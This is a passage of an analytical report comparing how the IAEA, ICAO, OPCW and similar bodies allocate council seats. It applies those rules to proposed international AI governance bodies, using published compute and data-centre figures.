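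| Vote | Seats | Winners | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| November 2024 | 2 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | 3 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | 2 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

Russia received the fewest votes of the four candidates for three OPCW Executive Council seats in 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). TASS stresses that Russia was only one vote short of the 66 it needed, which makes the defeat sound closer than it was, because one more vote would still have left Russia in fourth place. *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, TASS's report on the 2025 vote, does not list Ukraine among the winners.

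*For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributed Russia's 2023 defeat to its invasion of Ukraine and its violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the 2026 vote, Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, as saying that a state that uses banned chemicals as a weapon could not oversee the ban. As at ICAO, these objections did not concern the size of Russia's industry.

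In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that the 2026 voting formula was unfair because it forced Russia's supporters to vote for its direct rivals. The totals suggest that he described the procedure correctly. Poland, Estonia and Russia received 274 votes between them, which is exactly two for each of 137 states, as expected if every ballot had to name two countries. But Russia would have lost the seat anyway. Even if all 46 of its supporters had been forced to give their other vote to Estonia, Estonia would have had 65 votes without them, more than Russia's 46.

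Tarabrin also complained that the vote had in effect changed the "algorithm" in the convention, and that allied countries now held more than a third of the Council. Decisions of substance need 28 of the 41 members, so 14 can block one. His complaint has some basis in the text. The convention reserves one Eastern European seat, "as a rule", for a state with a leading chemical industry. In the year from May 2026 the region's members are Czechia, North Macedonia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine, which leaves out Russia and Poland, probably the group's two largest producers. But "as a rule" allows exceptions, and under the convention the Conference elects the Council, so the result was lawful even if it strained the formula.

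In TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026), his deputy, Azar Dzhioev, blamed EU and NATO countries for interfering in the region's choice and warned that any member could now demand a vote against a regional nominee it disliked. That is a reasonable worry about future elections, but the region had not nominated Russia. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW* (2025), from Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, explains that the Eastern European group could not agree on a "clean slate", meaning a list with only as many names as seats. Armenia was also a candidate that year, so five countries competed for three seats.

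Liberia could take its complaint to judges because the IMCO Assembly agreed to request an opinion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a request must likewise come from the Conference or the Council. The majority that has voted against Russia four times is unlikely to support a request for an opinion on whether the vote was lawful.

The Council's quotas may change next. TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* (2026) mentions an initiative by the Asian group to increase its share of the Council. The convention allows the Conference to review the Council's composition once members have destroyed their chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

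### What each measure invited

Registered tonnage was the clearest of the three measures and also the easiest to raise. A country can open a ship register by passing a law and charging low fees. Liberia opened its register in 1948 and had the third-largest fleet in IMCO within about ten years. It was competing for fees, but the tonnage also gave it a strong claim to a committee seat. Ownership would have been harder to inflate, but in 1960 nobody could measure it reliably. This is less of a problem now that the UN's trade and development body publishes tables of the world fleet by owner as well as by flag. Greece is at or near the top by owner, and Liberia and Panama are at or near the top by flag.

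The ILO's criterion was harder to manipulate, because a government cannot create an industrial workforce by passing a registration law. Governments argued instead about which statistics to use and whether to divide them by population. India won that argument in 1922 by appealing to an outside body with the power to decide. Governments that wanted to be on the IAEA's list had no comparable body to appeal to, which may be one reason why the expert group's work on indicators came to nothing.

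At the OPCW, the data matter less than agreement within each regional group. A group can settle its list in private without showing outsiders the figures, which avoids a public dispute over how to weight them. This works as long as the group's members can deal with one another. In Eastern Europe they could not after 2022, and once the full membership voted on the choice, strong published data no longer secured a state's seat.

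The three rules also differ in who can abolish them. IMCO's largest shipping nations had no veto over amendments, and their reserved places on the Maritime Safety Committee lasted from 1959 to 1978. The ILO's leading industrial states have had reserved seats since 1919, and abolishing those seats requires the agreement of at least five of the ten.

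## What AI governance proposals say about seats

Many proposals for an AI body cite the IAEA or ICAO as a model, but fewer say who would sit on the governing body. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published the post *Governance of Superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects, with the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They did not say which governments would run it, how they would vote, or whether the United States, OpenAI's home country, would have a guaranteed seat.

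That left out how seats would be allocated, which governments would fight over, as the IAEA's founders did. An authority that could stop a company from releasing a product would need a body to decide disputed cases.

### Proposals without a board

The *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, presents the IAEA, ICAO and the IMO as examples of how to coordinate rules across countries. The paper describes the IAEA Board as drawn from all regions "on the basis of their capabilities in nuclear science and technology". This conflates two rules, because capability decides only 13 of the 35 seats.

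The agencies were more interested in how these organisations audit states and agree on standards. They also warned that the comparison has limits. Governments took decades to agree on what makes aircraft and reactors safe, and inspectors can check a ship or a quantity of uranium in advance more easily than AI systems, some of which anyone can download and run. The summary recommends sharing tools, training and expertise within the UN but does not recommend a new AI agency, so there are no seats to allocate.

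*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies. It sorts them by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions or sharing benefits, and lists voting among the open questions. It presents the voting options as consensus or simple majority, leaving out reserved seats and weighted votes, although it cites the IAEA, which relies on reserved seats, as a possible model for a body with two mandates.

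Precedents do not settle who should get seats either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, takes some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT has no governing body of its own, while the Chemical Weapons Convention set up the OPCW's Executive Council. Drafters who borrow from both still have to decide whether to have a council and which states to put on it.

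### Reserved places and a norm

Of the proposals, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the IAEA formula. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum safety standards. Members would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. A country that lost certification could therefore lose a large part of its AI trade, so it matters who sits on the board.

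Trager and his co-authors recommend in their executive summary a board with "frontier AI states, and non-frontier AI states" as well as technical experts and civil society. They note that the IAEA Board has "places reserved for the most advanced nuclear technology states", and suggest that a similar approach would give the states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say. Representation would change as other countries caught up. They add that this approach would have to leave a voice for states without frontier AI.

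They do not say how many places to reserve, who would decide which states were most advanced and by what measure, or whether all votes would be equal. They also leave open whether the organisation would be part of the UN, a private non-profit, or a partnership between governments and companies. They cite the IAEA's reserved places for its ten most advanced members but omit the rule that adds the leading state from each region the ten leave uncovered. An AI board that copied only the first rule could have no reserved place for Africa or Latin America.

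Trager and his co-authors also identify a difficulty that the IAEA's founders faced in a milder form. The great powers broadly agree on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they compete on AI, and some governments might use inspections to learn about rival companies' systems. Under their proposal, national regulators would deal with the companies, and the international body would check the regulators. This also makes it easier to give a rival a seat, because the seat would bring less access to secrets.

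Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed that a council of 40 states oversee a body with much less power, the UN scientific panel on AI that governments were then negotiating. The UN General Assembly would elect the council for three-year terms. One option was to give each region three or four seats and leave the rest open to all candidates. With the UN's five regional groups, that would mean 15 to 20 regional seats and 20 to 25 open ones.

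For the leading states they recommended only "a norm of including leading AI countries", since leaving those countries out would damage the panel's credibility. A norm is weaker than ICAO's rule on states of chief importance. Russia lost its seat despite that rule and a custom lasting half a century, and a new council would have neither the rule nor the custom.

The stakes would be lower, though. The council would approve the scientists and the annual report. Changing the report's wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 members voted, and any member could add a footnote recording its disagreement. A leading state that lost an election could no longer vote on the wording or add a footnote, but it would not face inspections by a body it had no part in.

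### A shared veto or a majority of votes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until someone can build it safely. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which computers train AI models. The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

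Article III of their draft is the clearest statement on seats in any of these proposals. The first members of the Executive Council would be "the United States of America and the People's Republic of China". The Council would appoint the Director-General, approve surprise inspections, set policy and adopt the budget. Proposals would pass only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. The two could let other countries join discussions and see sensitive information, but not vote. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget.

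The four researchers expect the Council to grow and say that other states with significant power, or leverage over AI development, might join. But Article III has no test for admitting a third member. If the consensus rule covers admission, the United States and China could each keep any country out.

Forethought, a British research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from a different aim. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a plan for a group of mostly democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The author presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Votes would follow shares in the project:

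- The United States would own 52 per cent.
- Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea, the other founding members, would share 15 per cent.
- Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population.
- Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies among them would have no votes.

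The United States would win any ordinary vote on its own. Major decisions, such as the values the AI should follow and whether to release or deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to reach the two-thirds needed.

The rule for companies could weaken this check. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. Only the founders' rule would then restrain it, by requiring at least five of the other eight to agree. This is probably unintended, since the plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes as well as of the shares.

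Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. A country relying on the 10 per cent set aside for non-members would rarely come close to that threshold. Even India, with between a sixth and a fifth of the world's population, would receive only about 1 per cent.

Forethought argues elsewhere that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, and that the United States can handle the rest. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* left membership and voting shares for later work. Intelsat began in 1964 with an American company, Comsat, holding a majority of the votes, and its permanent agreement of 1973 limited any one member to 40 per cent. Forethought's draft treaty is also temporary, and a permanent one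 would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, but it might be less willing to give up control of the most capable AI in the world.

The proposals also differ over what would happen if another country caught up with the leaders.

| Proposal | Assured places at the start | How another state could gain one |
|---|---|---|
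| Trager and colleagues | The most advanced AI states, number not given | By developing more advanced AI, on a measure not yet chosen |
| Morse and colleagues | None, but a norm in favour of leading AI countries | By becoming a leading AI country, though it would still have to win elections |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Probably with the consent of both |
| Forethought | Nine named founders | By investing enough for a board seat, but without a founder's rights |

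Scher et al. and Forethought both name specific countries for seats, as the American plan for the ICAO Council did in 1944. A list of names is quicker to agree on than a formula, but it goes out of date, as the IAEA's list of four uranium producers did.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, adds Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)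 reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July.

SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither the United States nor any European Union member state is among them. Any state may join. A Council makes decisions and may admit observers and set up working groups. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

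SESEC does not report how many states will sit on the Council, how they will vote, or whether any will have a reserved seat. It says that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. The 37 states could all sit on the Council while the organisation is small. If WAICO grows to the size of ICAO, it will face the same choice between a large council that meets rarely and a small one that leaves most members out.

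China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation". *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by the Tsinghua University research institute CISS, presents it as strengthening the voice of developing countries. Even if every member has an equal vote, China will have influence beyond its vote because it hosts the headquarters and is the only member whose developers train models near the frontier. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

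### How existing bodies choose members

The UN scientific panel that Morse et al. wrote about now exists, but governments chose a different structure. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided that the panel would have 40 members serving three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation.

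The panel's rule limits every country to two of the 40 members, or 5 per cent, however many of the world's AI researchers work there, whereas a technology-weighted seat guarantees a leading state a minimum. The limit is reasonable for a body that only assesses evidence. If the panel had to decide whether a country had broken a treaty, the leading states would probably object to such a small share. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States complained that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, and would probably have done so whatever the rule on nationality.

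The network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, admits members by invitation. When it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They included Kenya, which had no frontier developers, but not China, whose developers were close to the frontier. The network has no treaty and makes no binding decisions, so it needs no formula for seats, and its founders could choose governments they expected to work well with.

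The United States and China also have a forum to themselves. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reports that China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The forum is the closest existing equivalent to the two-member council that Scher and his co-authors want, but its members only talk and cannot decide anything for other countries.

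### The case for reserved seats

The main argument is that leading states will not join without assured influence. Trager et al. write that some governments "may not participate in the regime at all" if they have no more say than anyone else, and accept that getting them to join may require some loss of equality. They list permanent seats, weighted voting and consensus as ways to give these governments more say. Scher et al. similarly argue that a treaty has to accommodate the United States and China because most frontier development happens there.

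This is plausible for joining but weaker for staying, since the United States walked out of both the ILO and the IAEA while holding reserved seats. The walkouts also suggest that leading states want more than a seat. A designated member of the IAEA Board has one vote in 35 and no veto. Of the two plans that give the most weight to the leaders' reluctance, one offers the United States and China a veto each, and the other offers the United States a majority. One guaranteed vote in a large council may not persuade a government powerful enough to refuse to join without special treatment.

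The argument also extends beyond the leaders. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. On those figures the treaty would depend on third countries quite soon, and they could ask for influence for the same reason. Scher and his co-authors reply that the two governments could bring nearly everyone else in with incentives, such as access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions. That may be right, but countries that join under pressure have less reason to report a neighbour's violations.

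A second argument is that the governing body needs the leading states' expertise. Morse and her co-authors want members from the countries with the most advanced AI systems, partly for this reason. But their plan places the expertise outside the council, in a committee of 15 to 20 scientists with no direct ties to government or industry, with companies advising from outside. They also write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks".

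That last point makes the argument weaker for AI than it was for nuclear power. In 1957 most of the people who understood reactors and enrichment worked for governments or under government contracts, so a government that ran a nuclear programme brought their knowledge to the board. An American or Chinese diplomat on an AI board would know only what companies had told their governments. A country with a good safety institute, such as the United Kingdom or Singapore, might understand a test report as well as a country with larger AI companies, so the expertise argument would favour giving it a seat too. Trager and his co-authors partly avoid the problem by putting technical experts on the board.

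The third argument is speed. Scher and his co-authors want rule changes to need the agreement of as few governments as possible, because AI develops quickly. *International AI Institutions* notes that small clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster. Forethought's proposal would let the United States decide most questions alone, partly for the same reason.

None of this requires the small body to consist of the leading states. An elected council of ten would also be small. *International AI Institutions* attributes the clubs' speed to the fact that their members already largely agree. The United States and China largely disagree, and if decisions required consensus, either could block them. Scher and his co-authors would let the Director-General change some limits immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

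Delay could also weaken the limits in their treaty. They note that improvements in algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable over time, yet the old limits stay in force if the Council cannot agree. Their treaty would restrict research into better algorithms, but if some of it continued, a limit of 10²⁴ operations that was strict in the first year could be loose by the fifth, and a single veto could prevent the Council from lowering it.

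### The case against

One objection to reserved seats is that they give states unequal status in an organisation that claims to treat them as equals. China and its partners make this objection for AI when they promise a fair and non-discriminatory organisation that any state can join, and the Tsinghua institute makes it on behalf of developing countries. Burma, Denmark and India raised the same objection to the IAEA draft.

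Trager and his co-authors reply that the places would belong to whichever states were most advanced at the time, so no country would have a permanent privilege. This would be a good answer if someone checked the ranking regularly. In the IAEA the outgoing Board checks it, and the Board has kept nearly the same list for decades. In an AI body, other states would have little reason to believe that their turn might come unless an outside judge decided which states qualified, as the League of Nations Council did when it put India on the ILO's list in 1922.

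The critics could also examine equal voting more closely. A body in which every state has one vote can still depend on one member's money, staff and technology. Reserved seats at least put unequal influence into a written rule that other governments can dispute. In an organisation like WAICO, that influence may be harder to see and so harder to challenge.

A more serious objection is that the states left out would bear much of the harm. Trager and his co-authors acknowledge that AI released in one country can be used in another almost at once, and that all countries have a stake in governing it but many have no real say. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. The Chief Executives Board wanted developing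 countries included for the same reason.

Forethought admits that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to prevent one country from making all the decisions. Its proposal offers other countries cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Scher et al. can also argue that, if their treaty works, a country with no vote is as safe from superintelligence as any other.

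These benefits are real, but the excluded countries would have to trust the members to keep providing them. Under the Scher draft, a country that stayed out could lose access to AI chips, and one that joined would have to accept limits it had no vote on. The IAEA handles this problem better than any of the AI plans that name the leading states, because it elects 22 of its 35 Board members. The Morse proposal's regional seats are similar. An AI council with a minority of reserved seats and an elected majority would give the leading states less than they want, but the other states could outvote them.

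The remaining objection is that the leading AI states would be judging themselves. Trager et al. call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern, and the Chief Executives Board advises the UN to take companies' advice without giving them a vote. Governments with large AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, because they could lose tax revenue, jobs or a military advantage if a ruling were strict. Under Article III of the Scher draft, the Council approves surprise inspections and acts by consensus. If that includes inspections on its members' own territory, the United States and China could each block inspections at home.

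Scher and his co-authors would reply that the United States and China would watch each other. Their draft supports each country's own intelligence gathering, so China could look for secret American data centres by satellite without the Council's permission. This might work well between two powerful states, but it does less for a country such as Kenya or Brazil, which has few satellites of its own and would learn only what the United States or China chose to reveal.

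Forethought's proposal relies on physical and technical safeguards, rather than votes, to restrain the project's largest shareholder. It would spread the project's data centres across the founding countries and give every founder's leaders access to a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over. They might work better than a vote, which a government can ignore. However, half the data centres would be on American soil, where American troops could reach them first.

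A simpler protection is to bar members from voting on their own cases, as ICAO does in disputes and the IAEA does not. None of the AI plans includes such a rule. It would be easy to add to a council of 35 or 40 members. In a council of only the United States and China, each would rule alone on the other's cases, and neither government would sign a treaty that allowed that.

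## Applying the IAEA and ICAO rules to AI: a worked example

None of the AI proposals specifies how to measure which states are most advanced, so it is unclear who would get the reserved seats unless a proposal names them. Published AI data are good enough to try out the IAEA and ICAO rules. The resulting councils are illustrations rather than forecasts, since no government has suggested applying these formulas to AI and a real body might choose other measures.

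### The indicators and their gaps

The nearest equivalent to a country's reactor capacity is the total power of its AI chips, usually called compute. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the American research institute Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6 per cent. Epoch calculated its shares from customs records and domestic production, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

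Epoch also keeps a database of "notable" AI models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are frequently cited. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, uses the database to count each country's models.

The United States is clearly first in private investment. American companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported, a ratio of 23 to 1. That comparison covers only two countries, too few to fill ten seats. Stanford's count of data centres, the buildings that house computers, goes down to 15th place. In the table, a dash means these sources give no separate figure.

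| Country | Data centres, 2025 | Notable AI models, 2025 | Share of compute since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,427 | 50 | 72% |
| Germany | 529 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 523 | 1 | – |
| China | 449 | 30 | About 10% |
| Canada | 337 | 1 | – |
| France | 322 | 1 | – |
| Australia | 314 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 298 | – | – |
| Russia | 251 | – | – |
| Japan | 222 | – | – |
| Brazil | 197 | – | – |
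| Mexico | 173 | – | – |
| Italy | 168 | – | – |
| India | 153 | – | 1.6% |
| Poland | 144 | – | – |
| South Korea | – | 5 | – |

Stanford warns that the data-centre counts ignore size, capacity and use, so a small building of office servers counts as much as a giant AI site. The model counts are also incomplete. Epoch recorded 95 notable models in 2025, but the countries on Stanford's chart account for 89, including one for Hong Kong. The remaining models, at least six, came from places the chart leaves out or have no country recorded. One extra model would put a country level with Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

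For compute, it is hard to identify the countries below second place. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, ranks countries by their AI clusters (large groups of linked chips), using an Epoch dataset. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, names the ten leaders as China, Finland, France, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

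That ranking needs a strong warning because it must include clusters that companies have only planned. It gives the United States the equivalent of 39.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but Stanford puts the whole world's stock at 17.1 million at the end of 2025. Counting planned clusters favours countries that announce their plans, which may be why China ranks low. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China off its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

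### The IAEA rule on three lists

The IAEA's current rule designates the ten most advanced members, plus the leading state in each area those ten don't cover. The next table sorts the three lists into the IAEA's eight areas. The last row shows how many designated seats each list would create.

| Area | Ten largest by AI clusters, built and planned | Ten largest by number of data centres | States with a notable model in 2025 |
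|---|---|---|---|
| North America | United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
| Latin America | None | None | None |
| Western Europe | Finland, France, Germany, United Kingdom | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | France, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | None | Russia | None |
| Africa | None | None | None |
| Middle East and South Asia | India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | None | None |
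| South East Asia and the Pacific | None | Australia | None |
| Far East | China, South Korea | China, Japan | China, South Korea |
| **Designated seats (illustration)** | **14** | **13** | **11 to 15** |

Only China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States are on all three lists. Canada, Germany and South Korea are on two. The other eight are on one: Finland, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for clusters, and Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia for data centres. The cluster and data-centre lists are both meant to show where the machines are, yet they share only five of their ten names.

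On the data-centre list, Brazil would lead Latin America, India would lead the Middle East and South Asia, and South Africa would probably lead Africa. The resulting 13 states are almost exactly the IAEA's present designated members, with the Netherlands in the seat that several Western European countries share. Large, rich countries have many data centres for the same reasons that they built nuclear industries, so the match doesn't mean that the IAEA's members are the natural leaders in AI. The list leaves out South Korea, which came third in notable models and which the IAEA has never treated as one of the most advanced.

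The model list can't fill ten places, because only six states on Stanford's chart had a notable model. The IAEA's rule is to seat "the ten members most advanced", with no minimum, so the outgoing board would have to choose four more from roughly 180 countries with none. Depending on where those four were, between one and five areas would be left to cover, and the most advanced state in each would also have no notable model.

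A small change near tenth place can decide whether a state has a seat. Japan is tenth with 222 data centres and Brazil is 11th with 197. If Brazil opened 26 more, it would take tenth place, and Japan would lose its seat because China would still cover the Far East. Brazil already had a seat as Latin America's leader, so nobody would replace Japan and the number of designated seats would fall from 13 to 12. A state ranked near tenth can therefore count on a seat only if it leads its area.

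Other indicators would change the order but would not help much with these choices. According to Stanford, China leads in the number of AI publications, citations and patents granted, so a research ranking would put it ahead of the United States, but both would have seats anyway. Per-capita figures would favour smaller states such as Switzerland and Singapore, which have the most AI researchers per head, and South Korea, which has the most AI patents per head.

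### What tenth place is worth

The United States and China hold about 82 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022, which leaves about 18 per cent for every other country. The tenth-placed country can hold at most 2.25 per cent, which is the share it would have if the third to tenth countries split all of the remainder equally. The United States therefore has at least 32 times as much compute as the tenth-placed country. The gap is much smaller in nuclear power, where the country with the tenth-largest reactor fleet has roughly a fourteenth of American capacity.

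The same arithmetic shows that a country's rank can be uncertain even when its share is known. If India's 1.6 per cent is on the same basis as Epoch's other figures, at most 11 countries, including India, could have a share that large besides the two leaders. India could therefore rank anywhere from third to 13th, which could put it inside or outside the top ten.

"Most advanced" would mean something different in an AI body than in the IAEA. The tenth state in a list of ten might have no developer near the frontier and rent most of its chips to foreign companies. A threshold would avoid this. A minimum of 5 per cent of compute would seat the United States, China and no more than three others, while a minimum of one notable model would seat six states. But a threshold does not produce a fixed number of seats, and it could leave the leaders nearly alone. The field is even narrower when measured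 by the compute used to train frontier models. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch's database, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total.

### An ICAO-style election

Under ICAO's rules, governments would make the choice. Suppose an AI assembly with the same 193 members set aside 11 seats for states of chief importance in AI, and the candidates were the seven countries on two or three of the lists, plus India, Japan, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. If every member voted, each candidate would need 97 votes to win a seat.

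Russia is the state most likely to miss out on a seat. It has the ninth-highest number of data centres, but if it won the same share of the vote as in Part One of ICAO's 2025 Council election, it would get 91 votes, six fewer than it needs.

China and the United States would be harder to reject. In 2025, after three years of war, 97 governments left Russia off their ballots in ICAO's Part One. That is also the number needed to defeat a candidate if all 193 members vote. If WAICO's 37 members all voted for China, it would still need 60 more votes. Some governments have a recent grievance against the United States. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that a new American rule requires licences for advanced chips going to non-American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Those governments could retaliate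 in a secret ballot, but they would be rejecting the country whose chips they want to buy.

Rejecting the United States would do more damage than rejecting Russia did at ICAO. The council would have no member with authority over most of the world's compute, and the American government might then refuse to cooperate with the council's inspectors.

An extra candidate could also unseat a popular state. If 12 countries stood and all 193 voters used their 11 votes, the 2,123 votes would average about 177 per candidate, and the country in last place could lose with more than 170. A state that few others object to, such as Finland, would probably do better there than a leading AI power.

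### A chemical weapons quota

The next table, again only an illustration, ranks states on AI separately within each region, following the OPCW's method, and fills the OPCW's 16 reserved seats. It uses the OPCW's regions, so Australia, Canada and the United States are in the Western group.

| Region | Reserved seats | Leaders by number of data centres | States with a notable model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
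| Africa | 3 | None in the top 15 | None |
| Asia | 4 | China, Japan, India and one other | China, South Korea |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | Russia | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Brazil, Mexico and one other | None |
| Western Europe and other states | 5 | United States, Germany, United Kingdom, Canada, France | United States, Canada, France, United Kingdom |
| **Total** | **16** | **11 named** | **6** |

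Africa and Latin America would each have three reserved seats instead of one. Developing countries would hold more of the technology seats, but the seats would be less closely tied to technical capability, since ten of the 16 could go to states that had no notable model. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, citing an analysis by the University of Oxford, reports that only 33 countries host data centres capable of running or training AI and only 24 have compute suited to training advanced models. Some states seated as the most advanced in their region would therefore have very little AI capacity.

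The quota also moves the close contest to regions with many strong candidates. Australia ranks seventh in the world by number of data centres but would lose the fifth Western seat to France, which has eight more. Under the IAEA rule, Australia would qualify easily, and even if it fell out of the top ten, it might still get a seat as the most advanced state in its area. India ranks 14th and would have a seat under either rule.

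The result would be stranger under the cluster ranking, because China could lose its reserved seat to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates on the strength of data centres that have not been built yet. The ranking includes five Asian states for four reserved seats, and lists China and India among those with relatively little capacity. The regional group could correct this, since the OPCW's rule applies only "as a rule", but it would then be choosing members by its own judgment rather than by the data.

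### Chip and equipment makers

Some countries matter to AI mainly because others depend on their factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the leading makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply specialised chemicals and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan are on only one of the three lists above, and they are there for their data centres rather than for what they supply to chipmakers.

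These countries resemble the uranium producers of 1956, for whom the IAEA's founders reserved two seats. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and several new producers soon appeared. Chipmaking has been much harder to copy because, as Stanford notes, every stage requires decades of experience, special equipment and a great deal of money. The suppliers' claim to a seat could therefore last longer than Portugal's did.

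A government that licenses exports of chipmaking machines can also help enforce an agreement, because it can slow another country's AI industry without inspecting its data centres. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips dos EUA* (2026), a report on a Brazilian news site, says that the United States has tried to block sales of the Dutch company ASML's advanced machines for this reason. An AI body that wanted to limit compute would need the Dutch government's cooperation more than that of most states with larger data centres. This leverage is an argument for giving the Netherlands a seat, but it does not show that Dutch officials would be better at judging whether a model was safe.

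Adding chips and equipment to the definition of "most advanced", as the IAEA did with source materials, would not guarantee seats for the states that make them. The board would still have to weigh a chip factory against a set of leading models, and the IAEA's experts could not solve that kind of weighting problem. A separate category would be simpler. ICAO already has one for states that contribute most to the facilities others use, and chips are facilities in much the same sense as radio beacons. To avoid repeating the IAEA's 1956 mistake of naming countries, the text should describe only the contribution.

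### Taiwan

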